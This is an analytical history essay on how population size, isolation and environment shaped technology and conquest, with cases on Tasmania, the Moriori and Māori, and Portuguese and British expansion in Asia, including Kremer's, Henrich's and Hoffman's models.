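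Fish bones disappear at about the same time. They are common in older sites, and Henrich cites an estimate that fish once supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat. By 3,800 years ago, there are none anywhere on the island. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians ate shellfish but refused fish with disgust. One archaeologist suggested that Tasmanians never fished, and that the old bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich objects that seal bones continue into later layers, after the fish bones stop.

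A small population could have invented tools more slowly than the mainlanders, or lost tools it already had. Researchers have modelled these two processes separately.

### Kremer's model of invention

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* farming raises population, and larger populations then support specialists. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a more direct link. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone in contact with the inventors can use them. If A is the level of technology and p the population, then

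(dA/dt) / A = gp

where g is how much each person adds. Kremer also assumes that better technology feeds more people until income per person falls back to its old level. Population therefore grows in step with technology:

(dp/dt) / p = kp

The constant k combines g with a measure of how quickly output per worker falls as more people work the same land. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating.

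Kremer's estimates of world population broadly fit this pattern until recent decades. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from AD 1 to 1600. The early figures are very rough, but growth clearly sped up.

In Kremer's model, a populous country need not be richer than its neighbours, because the neighbours can borrow its inventions. His example is Belgium, which is richer than the more populous Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because Belgians make better use of technology from everywhere. So evidence from former colonies that densely populated places did worse does not refute the model. To test the model, Kremer needed regions that had no contact with each other, and rising seas had created such regions.

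Suppose that every region had the same technology and population density, d₀, when the seas cut it off. A larger region then had more people, and so more inventions. After t years, the density in a region with land area T should be

d = 1 / (1/d₀ − kTt)

The table compares Kremer's estimates for about 1500 with the model's results.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² | People per km² in the model |
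|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. Flinders Island, which is also in Bass Strait but much smaller than Tasmania, fits the pattern too, because its population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

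The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. It matches the Old World's density exactly only because Kremer chose k to make it match. The Americas' density was over six times what the model predicts, or about 28 times if they had 60.5 million people, Koch and colleagues' median estimate. With Kremer's value of k, the Old World's population would also have become infinite before 1600. The calculation is best treated as an illustration, since it rests on assumptions that Kremer himself calls heroic.

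Eurasia, the largest landmass, had the most people but also the most large mammals to domesticate, so comparing landmasses cannot separate Kremer's explanation from Diamond's. Kremer's basic model also cannot explain how Tasmanians lost bone tools, because technology never declines in it. Kremer notes that one could add a rate at which people forget technology.

### How a small population could lose a skill

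Henrich's model explains how a population can lose skills without assuming that Tasmanians were less intelligent than other people. In the model, N people learn a craft such as making fishing nets. Each person has a skill level z, which covers both knowledge and dexterity, and the average is z̄. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

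Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The most common result is α below the expert's skill, and β measures how widely the results spread. A craft that is hard to copy has a large α. If learners try many different things, β is large, which helps because some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements.

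The change in average skill from one generation to the next is a gain minus a loss. The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean. The loss comes from imperfect copying, and averages α − 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler. So

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

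Skill grows if this is positive and declines if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, N* is about 616 people. If it is 9, N* is about 4,550. (A computer file, which anyone can copy exactly, would survive in a population of one.)

N includes only the people who might learn a particular craft. Starting from 4,000 Tasmanians, Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 people, or 800 without the oldest. That is enough to keep the easier skill but not the harder one.

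Suppose contact with the mainland had once kept the pool at 5,000. With β set to 1, the harder skill would then have improved by about 0.09 per generation. In a pool of 1,000, it would decline by about 1.5 per generation. The easier skill would still improve, but by 0.5 instead of 2.1. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while other tools disappeared. It could also explain why lost tools did not return. A clever person might reinvent the net, but learners would soon lose the skill again.

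Adding 1 to α/β multiplies the threshold N* by about 2.7, and nobody has measured this ratio for any Tasmanian tool. The result also depends on the population estimate. If Tasmania had 20,000 people, the same method gives a pool of 4,000 to 5,000, which might have been enough even for the harder skill. The model therefore shows how isolation could have caused the losses, but doesn't establish that it did.

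### Whether Tasmanians lost their hardest skills

Henrich's account predicts that Tasmanians gave up the skills that were hardest to learn, but Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that they did not. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and pierced shells for necklaces. They also kept a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories, many of them surely harder to learn than sharpening a bone.

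This is a serious problem for Henrich's account of Tasmania. Henrich had already suggested one possible answer, that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. Although a bone awl is a simple tool, sewing a fitted cloak with it is complex, and people who forgot how to sew would have had less use for awls. But old clothing rarely survives, so archaeologists cannot easily check whether earlier Tasmanians had better clothes. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on the Tasmanian case.

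Other researchers think Tasmanians' simple tools suited their environment. The anthropologist Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on the combination of how risky their food supply is and how often they move camp. On this view, people on a mild island with plenty of seals, shellfish and wallabies had little reason to make elaborate equipment.

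Henrich answers climate-based explanations mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Like the Tasmanians, its people hunted seals and birds on a cold, windy coast, but they had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. But Tierra del Fuego is ten degrees further south than Tasmania and colder, so Read's theory would also predict more elaborate tools there. The mainland side of Bass Strait is a better comparison because its climate is not much harsher than Tasmania's. People there still had far more tools, so climate alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

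Evidence from the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off Australia's north coast, is also inconclusive. They had little contact with the mainland, and in one comparison of 23 foraging peoples, their equipment for getting food tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest. Henrich attributes this to isolation, but foragers in the tropics, where the Tiwi lived, tend to have simpler equipment anyway.

### Tests on other peoples

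Islands are good places to test this theory because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. Those with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples on several continents.

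Mark Collard later joined Vaesen in arguing that the evidence as a whole was against the theory. They counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as a risky environment. Only two supported population size, and neither accounted for specialisation. A large society can support full-time smiths, who become skilled through practice, and this would link population size to technology even if Henrich's model were wrong.

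Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the six studies with negative results used much the same data, and that one of them had tested nothing. They also objected that the negative studies used the size of each ethnic group. The theory is about how many people share knowledge, and a band of 300 that trades and marries with its neighbours may draw on the ideas of thousands. This second objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if a small group has complex tools, a defender can always suppose that it had more contact with outsiders than anyone recorded.

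Read's strongest cases are two Inuit groups, the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik of east Greenland. Each had only a few hundred people to learn from, but both made complex tools. This contradicts the model unless Arctic hunters copied one another unusually accurately, as people might when a badly made harpoon could lead to starvation. However, the Polar Inuit also lost the kayak and the bow in the nineteenth century, and did not have them again until migrants from Baffin Island brought them back in the 1860s.

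Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn as the model assumes. In small societies, children learn many skills from their parents, and simulations in which everyone learns only from a parent show no effect of population size. Henrich had already considered a mixture. If a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, then

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same as long as p is above zero. This result optimistically assumes that children, on average, lose no skill when they copy a parent.

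Field studies support the idea of a mixture. Most of the Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned their skills from a parent, but the same study reported that young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. In Tonga, another researcher estimated α and β among women learning a difficult weaving technique, and found that the women could plausibly lose it if their teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers reconstructed it from an old piece in a museum.

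### Experiments with small groups

Derex and colleagues (2013) studied group size in the laboratory, where researchers can decide who learns from whom. They showed groups of 2 to 16 people how to make two tools in a computer game, one simple and one complex. The complex tool earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool for good and settle for the simple one. Henrich and colleagues, who include Derex, cite similar results from experiments with knots and jigsaw puzzles.

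Having more people to learn from did not help in every task. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four planes by earlier participants. Of these groups, only those who saw one plane made planes that flew further over successive rounds, and they improved no more than people who worked alone. Those who saw several may have had too much to remember.

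These experiments show that small groups can lose skills in the way Henrich proposed, at least when a task is hard and people can see who does it best. They provide little evidence about how small a population must be before it loses skills, because a group of sixteen players lasts for an afternoon, while the dispute about Tasmania concerns a thousand or more people over thousands of years.

### Size and connection

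Researchers now pay more attention to how people are connected. In the simplest version of an earlier model, from *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), the number of tools a population can keep grows with the square of its size. Joining two separate groups of size N would then raise the number of tools they can keep from at most 2N² to 4N², in suitable units.

Population size has a much weaker effect in the model from the 2025 paper *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*. When everyone can learn from everyone else, culture grows only with the logarithm of population, so doubling the population helps as much at 1,000 people as at one million. Adding connections between people always raised the level of development the population reached, but reduced the number of different things people invented, because they copied more and explored less.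 The average payoff was highest with a moderate number of connections.

Evidence from real populations is also mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) notes that toolkits and rates of invention often follow the logarithmic pattern, but that music and languages do not clearly change faster in larger populations. The evidence may better support the generalisation that population size matters more for farmers than for foragers, which *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) mentions as a possibility. The two favourable studies, one of Pacific islanders and one of farmers and herders, fit this generalisation. Tasmanians were foragers, so if it is right, they were a poor choice of example.

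Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, looked for a threshold in the archaeology of Colombia. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to its population. Population growth became about 13 times faster around 3,600 years ago, and the earliest goldwork and raised fields date from soon afterwards, when the climate was fairly stable. The researchers suggest that contact among enough people, rather than hardship, led to more invention.

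The dates are too uncertain to show that population growth came first. The change in growth could have happened between about 3,800 and 3,300 years ago, and the oldest gold object is about 3,540 years old. People in the Andes had worked gold for centuries by then, so people in Colombia may have learned it from them. Raised fields could also have caused some of the growth, because they produce more food. Pottery and plant cultivation had appeared thousands of years earlier, when there were far fewer people. This is consistent with the model, in which a small population can still adopt single inventions slowly, but it leaves only two technologies that support the idea of a threshold.

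### Diamond and the number of minds

Diamond had used much the same idea before *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a *Discover* essay about Tasmania and Flinders Island, he argued that isolation contributed to the different rates of technological development in Australia, the Americas and Eurasia. Kremer cites him for the view that Tasmania had simple technology because it had few people.

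The geographic differences Diamond describes might also matter because they affect population size. A large continent holds more people, farming lets more people live on the same land, and easy routes let them learn from one another. The Incas and the peoples of Mexico had large populations but little contact, so neither could build much on what the other knew. Someone is also more likely to cross a barrier when more people live on either side of it, which could help explain why farming spread faster in Eurasia even if the barriers there were no easier to cross.

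Population size cannot replace the rest of Diamond's explanation. The Incas had millions of subjects but no horses, because there were none in the Americas to domesticate. Population size also doesn't explain why the conquerors came from Spain rather than China, which had many times Spain's population in 1500.

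## The Chatham Islands and New Zealand: related peoples, different outcomes

Nobody knows how alike Tasmanians and mainland Australians were when the sea divided them. Polynesians separated much more recently. Over roughly two thousand years, the descendants of one seafaring people settled islands ranging from coral atolls to mountainous New Zealand. They started with similar crops, tools and beliefs, but by the time Europeans came, some lived in small groups of foragers and others under hereditary rulers with tens of thousands of subjects. Diamond therefore treats Polynesia as a natural experiment in the effects of an island's size, climate and isolation.

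His main example is the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of New Zealand. New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* dates their arrival to between 1000 and 1400. Most scholars think they came from New Zealand, though Moriori tradition holds that the first settlers sailed directly from eastern Polynesia. Either way, they were close relatives of the Māori. In 1923 the ethnologist Henry Skinner compared artefacts and disproved the story that the Moriori were an inferior race whom the Māori had driven out of New Zealand. Generations of New Zealand schoolchildren learned that story, and a school magazine was still printing it in 1946.

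### Foragers and farmers

The Chathams were too cold for the tropical crops that Polynesians carried. In one Moriori tradition, a voyager called Kahu planted sweet potatoes there and sailed away when they failed. Moriori lived on seals, fish, birds and the kernels of the kopi tree, whose groves they planted and tended. At their peak they numbered about 2,000, in nine tribes. They chose leaders for skills such as fishing or catching birds rather than for birth, according to an encyclopedia entry by Davis and Solomon.

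They had also outlawed killing. According to tradition, a chief named Nunuku imposed the ban after a war between groups of migrants, and Moriori ostracised people who broke it. Two angry men could still hit each other with a rod as thick as a thumb, but they had to stop as soon as one of them bled.

Māori in the warmer parts of New Zealand grew and stored sweet potatoes, lived under hereditary chiefs and often fought over land. They probably numbered about 100,000 when Captain Cook arrived in 1769.

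Diamond traces these differences to the islands themselves. Foragers on the Chathams had no surplus to support specialists or powerful chiefs, and they had to learn to live together because no other land was within reach. New Zealand's North Island had room for a large farming population whose tribes were often at war. He thinks the result of the two peoples' meeting was easy to predict.

### The invasion of 1835

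Ngāti Tama and Ngāti Mutunga, the tribes that invaded the Chatham Islands, were themselves refugees. In the 1820s, Waikato tribes armed with European muskets drove several neighbouring tribes, including these two, south from Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. *Moriori history and Treaty politics* (2016), a blog post, attributes the country's instability in these years to European muskets and money. The two tribes settled around what is now Wellington but quarrelled with their allies over the spoils of war.

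By 1835 the tribes were preparing to attack the South Island. Then one of their people, Paki Whara, came home from a whaling voyage and described the Chathams. An elder quoted in Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* remembered him saying that the inhabitants "do not understand how to fight, and they have no weapons". *The Migration to the Chatham Islands*, a chapter by the ethnographer Percy Smith, explains that the tribes changed their target because Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, "were rapidly acquiring arms".

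The tribes crossed in the *Rodney*, a trading brig from Sydney, which by most accounts they had seized. The captain recalls in *Ships and the Sea*, a newspaper column, that they had first refused to sell him whalebone unless he agreed to take them. The brig carried about 470 people in mid-November and another 430 two weeks later. New Zealand Geographic's *Moriori, a pride reborn*, by the historian Michael King, lists their cargo as 78 tonnes of seed potatoes, 20 pigs and seven canoes.

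Most of the first party were ill from overcrowding and thirst when they landed, and Moriori fed and nursed them. The newcomers then began to claim the land by walking across it, as was their custom, and killed some of the Moriori.

In early 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met for three days to decide what to do. The young men wanted to fight, and argued that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Moriori could not break Nunuku's law, and the council agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands. When the Moriori went home, the invaders attacked them.

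Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number killed at around 300, about a sixth of the population. According to the NZ Herald, an 1862 petition by Moriori elders named 226 people killed and 1,366 who had died of "despair". The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) notes that the 1,366 included deaths from other causes. Adding the 101 survivors counted in 1862 brings the petition's total to 1,693, close to the usual estimate of 1,700 Moriori in 1835. Another count found about 160 survivors.

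Killing therefore accounts for only about one in seven of the deaths in the petition. The other deaths occurred during more than 25 years of slavery, when captors overworked Moriori, separated families and forbade them to marry or have children. Epidemics of measles and influenza on the islands in 1838 and 1840 killed both Moriori and Māori, so nobody can say how many Moriori would have died without slavery.

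Moriori slaves grew potatoes that Māori sold to whalers and, later, to the Australian goldfields. In Peru, the Spanish Crown's need for labour gave officials some reason to keep native communities alive, but on the Chathams, Māori profited from Moriori labour and yet kept Moriori from having the children who would have been the next generation of workers. On the mainland, Māori conquerors often married into defeated tribes, partly to secure their claim to the land. On the Chathams they generally forbade such marriages, so Māori custom alone doesn't explain how they treated the Moriori.

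### How much the environment explains

The Chathams were too cold for sweet potatoes but good for ordinary potatoes, which came from the Andes and reached New Zealand on European ships. Within a few years of the invasion, the islands were exporting food. The land had been suitable for farming, but Moriori had lacked a crop that would grow there. This supports Diamond's emphasis on domesticated plants and animals, but it also limits his argument, because European trade had made a suitable crop available by 1835.

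Climate is a weaker explanation for the ban on killing. Māori in the southern half of the South Island also had few crops, and according to Te Ara they were fewer than the Moriori. Yet Ngāi Tahu, who lived there, went to war and bought muskets. Isolation may have mattered more, since people who could not leave a small group of islands had good reason to end their feuds. But no other Polynesian people is known to have lived by foraging in such isolation, so there is no second case to show whether those conditions usually led to peace.

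In *Moriori*, Solomon (2019), himself a Moriori leader, rejects the idea that his ancestors were simply weak. He describes their refusal to fight as a conscious decision and the invasion as a clash between two Polynesian cultures. The debate at the council supports him, because the young men and the elders lived on the same islands but disagreed about whether to fight.

Diamond told Laichas that he uses islands as examples because the same problems occur there as on continents, but develop faster and more clearly. But small islands differ from continents when it comes to the effects of custom. Diamond expects competition to eliminate harmful customs on a continent, but the Moriori had no outside competitors for centuries, so a rule set by one chief could last for 24 generations. Custom may therefore have mattered more in Polynesia than it would have in the middle of Eurasia.

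Diamond's explanation also does not easily explain why the attack came in 1835. Māori had farmed and fought for centuries before then, with no known attack on the Chathams. Shand writes in *The occupation of the Chatham Islands by the Maoris in 1835* that they learned about the islands because many Māori had joined the crews of whaling and sealing ships. They also needed a European ship to get there in such numbers. Their own dugout canoes capsized in the rough seas around the Chathams, while the Moriori's reed rafts stayed upright because waves could wash through them. King says that the Māori arrivals laughed at the rafts and then depended on Moriori to fish from them.

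The Moriori had a real chance of winning during the eighteen days between the landings of the two parties, when about 1,700 of them shared the islands with some 470 newcomers, most of whom were sick. But they did not know then that the newcomers meant to take the land. By the time of the council, the number of newcomers had doubled. The Moriori still outnumbered them, but that might not have been enough, because the newcomers had muskets and the Moriori had no experience of war.

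Even a delay could have changed who owned the islands. Britain annexed them in 1842, and in 1870 the Native Land Court decided who held the land, giving most weight to who had possessed it in 1840. It awarded about 97 percent to Māori, although nearly all of them had by then gone home to Taranaki. If the Moriori had held out for five years, until 1840, the same rule would have favoured them.

King gives the environment some weight, describing how the settlers developed a new way of life on the Chathams. But he attributes the Moriori's subjugation directly to their custom of not fighting even in self-defence, and their later poverty largely to the court's decision. His explanation is more convincing than Diamond's claim that the outcome was predictable. Farming and frequent war gave Māori a large advantage, but the invaders chose the Moriori because of this custom, having just decided not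 to attack a tribe that was arming itself.

### Māori and Aboriginal Australians facing Britain

Within a few years, Māori themselves faced a much stronger newcomer, the British. They lost most of their land but on the whole kept more political power than Aboriginal Australians did. About 18 percent of New Zealanders now identify as Māori, while fewer than 4 percent of Australians identify as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

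*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online essay by a self-described layperson, suggests reasons for the difference. Māori farmed, lived more densely and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. Māori were also useful trading partners, quickly adopted firearms and built strong forts. Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when public opinion had changed.

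The evidence from farming supports Diamond's explanation, but the history of Māori migration mattered as much as the land they reached. New Zealand had almost nothing for its first settlers to domesticate, and Māori farmed because their ancestors had brought crops with them. Farming also let Māori grow potatoes and raise pigs to trade to visiting ships for muskets, while most Aboriginal groups had much less that a ship's captain would buy.

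Chiefs also fit Diamond's chain, because farming societies more often develop hereditary rank. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. But Britain also chose whose leaders to recognize. In 1835 the settler John Batman made an agreement with Aboriginal elders near present-day Melbourne, and the governor of New South Wales declared it void because the Crown already claimed the land. The agreement was hardly fair, but it shows that a lack of people to sign was not the only reason Australia had no treaty.

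The order of events supports historians who stress politics and chance. Britain began settling Australia in 1788 by landing about a thousand people, most of them convicts, at Sydney. In New Zealand, whalers, traders and missionaries came first, and only about 2,000 Europeans lived there in 1840. Māori therefore had decades to learn about Europeans before settlers arrived in large numbers. Disease widened the difference, because smallpox killed many of the Aboriginal people around Sydney in 1789, while New Zealand had no comparable smallpox epidemic.

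Māori armed themselves quickly largely because their tribes were competing with one another. The northern chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and came back through Sydney with several hundred muskets. Once he had used them against his enemies, other tribes had to find guns or risk destruction. This is the kind of competition Diamond has in mind, but the wars between Māori tribes killed perhaps 20,000 people, many more than later died fighting the British, and displaced the people who invaded the Chathams.

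Māori had built fortified villages, called pā, long before they had guns. Once guns arrived, they added trenches and underground shelters to protect the defenders from musket and artillery fire. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori beat off an assault by a British force of some 1,700. Their skill came partly from a long history of fighting over farmland and partly from recent experience. It did not prevent defeat, because Britain could send thousands more soldiers. The colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares of land. But the fighting made conquest expensive, and some tribes in the centre of the North Island kept control of their territory until the 1880s.

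The institutional explanation does little to account for the difference between the two cases, because both countries had a healthy climate for settlers and both are now rich. Acemoglu and colleagues never meant it to explain why the British treated the two native peoples differently.

The later date of settlement is the most serious alternative to the explanations based on Māori society. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the empire, and in 1837 a parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of native peoples. The British officials who drafted the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840 had different instructions and critics from the officials who founded Sydney.

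The date cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Britain founded South Australia in 1836 without making a treaty. Britain promised in the colony's founding document to respect land that Aboriginal people occupied, but colonists largely ignored the promise. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain had already treated the rest of the continent as its own for almost fifty years.

In 1836 James Busby, Britain's representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in Sydney that the Moriori of the Chathams would probably face "extermination or enslavement", but the authorities did nothing. Britain took over the islands in 1842, after it had begun to abolish slavery elsewhere, but sent no official there until 1855. The Moriori remained slaves until 1863. British humanitarians held the same views about the Moriori as about the Māori, but the Moriori had no weapons to make officials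 fear them and controlled no trade that officials wanted to keep.

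## The Indian Ocean and Bengal: conquest without epidemics

In Asia, Europeans met peoples who had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries and who already had horses, steel and gunpowder. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, points out that germs and domesticated animals therefore cannot explain what Europeans achieved there. Within twenty years of reaching India in 1498, the Portuguese were making Asian merchants pay for safe passage across much of the Indian Ocean. By 1765 a British trading company had the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had more people than Britain.

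### Ports and sea lanes

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's settlements in Asia from 1509 to 1515, is the third commander in Kokotajlo's argument about AI. He wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding a few harbours that merchants could hardly avoid.

Timoji, a Hindu sea captain, encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa, which belonged to the Muslim sultanate of Bijapur. Albuquerque took the port in early 1510, lost it to Bijapur's army within months, and took it again in November, when his men killed thousands of its Muslim inhabitants. In 1511 he sailed with about 1,200 men to Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China. By Hoffman's account, the defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one, but the Portuguese landed and turned back war elephants with their pikes. Chinese merchants had lent the Portuguese boats. The sultan had plenty of cannon, according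 to Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak*, so the defenders already knew firearms.

In 1507 Albuquerque forced the king of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute, but had to leave when some of his captains deserted. He came back in 1515, built a fortress and kept the king on his throne as a vassal. He failed to take Aden, so he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals.

These conquests gave Portugal ports and customs revenue but hardly any inland territory. Asian ships had to buy Portuguese passes and pay duties at Portuguese ports, or risk capture. Portuguese forts were very hard to take as long as ships could supply them. In 1568 the sultan of Aceh attacked Malacca with over 15,000 men and 200 cannon, but gave up after a month. Hoffman thinks he failed because he had no heavy siege guns and his men did not know how to dig the zigzag trenches that protected European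 besiegers.

Away from the coast, the Portuguese did much worse. They invaded the mountain kingdom of Kandy, in Ceylon, in 1594, 1630 and 1638. Each time, Kandyan soldiers armed mostly with bows and spears ambushed the invading army, destroyed it and killed its commander.

In *Empires of the weak*, the political scientist Jason Sharman (2019) argues that Europeans dominated the sea largely by default, because Asian rulers cared mainly about land and had little interest in fighting for sea routes. His argument fits the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India and could tolerate a few foreign forts. It fits Egypt and the Ottoman Empire less well, since both sent fleets against the Portuguese in India and failed to drive them out.

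### How the East India Company gained Bengal

Britain's East India Company had already fought the Mughals in 1686 over its trading rights in Bengal, and lost. Its envoys had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon, and the Company paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

By the 1750s the Mughal Empire was too weak to punish the Company as Aurangzeb had. His descendants had fought over the throne after he died in 1707, the Marathas of western India had taken several provinces, and the Persian ruler Nadir Shah had sacked Delhi in 1739. Bengal's governors, the nawabs, still acknowledged the emperor but ruled independently.

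In 1756 a new young nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta after it refused to stop fortifying it. Robert Clive retook the town with troops and warships from Madras, many of which Britain had sent to India to fight the French. He then joined a plot that had begun at the nawab's court. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who lent to the nawabs and handled much of Bengal's tax revenue, wanted to replace Siraj, who had threatened them. Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders, was willing to take his place and promised the Company 10 million rupees for its losses at Calcutta, and more for its soldiers and officials.

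At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, and the nawab, Siraj, had about 50,000. Most of the nawab's army was under Mir Jafar and other conspirators and did not fight, so the battle is poor evidence that European troops could defeat an Indian army many times their size. The Company lost about twenty men. Siraj fled, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed.

Mir Jafar could not pay all he had promised, so in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. The new nawab trained soldiers in the European style and tried to stop the Company's employees from trading without paying duty. When this led to war, he fled west and allied with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The Company defeated their combined army at Buxar in October 1764 with about 7,000 men, some 6,000 of them Indian.

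Buxar is much better evidence than Plassey that the Company's army was superior, because it was a real battle in which the Company had more than 800 casualties. But the Company's opponents were divided there too. The ruler of Awadh had arrested Mir Qasim shortly before, and the emperor took little part in the fighting.

In August 1765 the emperor Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive told the Company's directors to expect about 25 million rupees in revenue, of which 12.2 million would remain after paying for the government, the army, the nawab's allowance and the emperor's tribute. The emperor had little power left, but his grant gave the Company a legal claim that Bengal's landholders and officials recognised, and they continued to collect the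 taxes much as before.

The Company could now pay for an army in India with Indian taxes. Bankers lent it money against this revenue, and it paid its soldiers more regularly than many Indian rulers did. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 100,000 troops, most of them Indian.

When the rains failed in Bengal in 1769, the East India Company continued to demand most of its usual revenue, and millions starved. Governor Warren Hastings later estimated that a third of the population had died, though some historians think this is too high. But the population recovered, and few Europeans settled there. The Company needed Bengalis to pay taxes and make the cloth it wanted.

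### Hoffman's tournament

Firearms came from China, but Europeans were the ones who kept improving them. To explain why, Hoffman argues that war improves weapons only when rulers also spend heavily on it. Constant war, the usual explanation, is not enough, since India's states were also always at war in the eighteenth century, yet they copied most of their new weapons and tactics from Europe.

In his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who goes to war pays a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system, then decides how much to spend on fighting. Raising money also has a political cost, because taxpayers may resist or rebel. This cost is c₁ per unit of spending for one ruler and c₂ for the other. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of what the two spend. If each chooses the best amount given what the other spends, their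 total spending is

Z = P / (c₁ + c₂)

and the first ruler wins with probability c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and both political costs are 1. The rulers spend 50 between them, and each can expect to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If one ruler's political cost rises to 4, he will win only one time in five and can expect to gain 4, so a fixed cost of 5 would keep him at peace. If both have a political cost of 4, each can again expect to gain 25, so they will go to war as readily as in the first case but spend only 12.5 between them. Hoffman thinks eighteenth-century India was like this, and that its wars were frequent but underfunded.

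Spending improves weapons because armies learn by fighting. Hoffman treats each unit of spending as a random draw from the improvements possible with the knowledge of the time. The best draw becomes the new standard, which both sides can copy before the next war. If the possible improvements are spread evenly from 0 to a limit a, the best of Z draws averages aZ/(Z + 1), or 0.8a after four draws and 0.9a after nine. In 1500, old weapons such as the bow were already near their limit, but guns could still improve a great deal.

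Hoffman's model gives four conditions for rapid progress: frequent war, heavy spending, reliance on gunpowder rather than older weapons, and easy access to rivals' inventions. He argues that only western Europe met all four without interruption. China put much of its effort into cavalry to fight nomads, against whom early guns were less useful. Japan had improved its guns and tactics during its civil wars, but largely stopped after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country around 1600. In 1776 taxes came to about 180 grams of silver per person in England and 61 in France, but only about 8 in China.

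Taxes are also Hoffman's main evidence of political costs, which nobody can observe directly. When one ruler raised less money than another who fought for the same prize, Hoffman infers that raising it was harder for that ruler. This inference is reasonable, but it means that low Ottoman taxes, for example, cannot also be an independent test of the model.

The evidence that European weapons improved is much stronger. Between 1600 and 1750, bayonets, flintlocks and paper cartridges raised the French infantry's rate of successful fire from 0.2 to 2 shots per man per minute, an increase of about 1.5 percent a year. In England, the price of a pistol relative to that of a spade fell to about a sixth of its earlier level between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries.

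Comparisons with Asia depend on fewer prices. Relative to food, a musket in the early seventeenth century cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France, and a gun in India in 1819 cost nearly 50 percent more than in Britain. But the Indian gun was cheaper in silver, at 54 grams against 74 in Britain, and cost more relative to food only because food was half the price in India. The Chinese muskets cost more even in silver, so the evidence for a European lead over China is stronger than for one over India.

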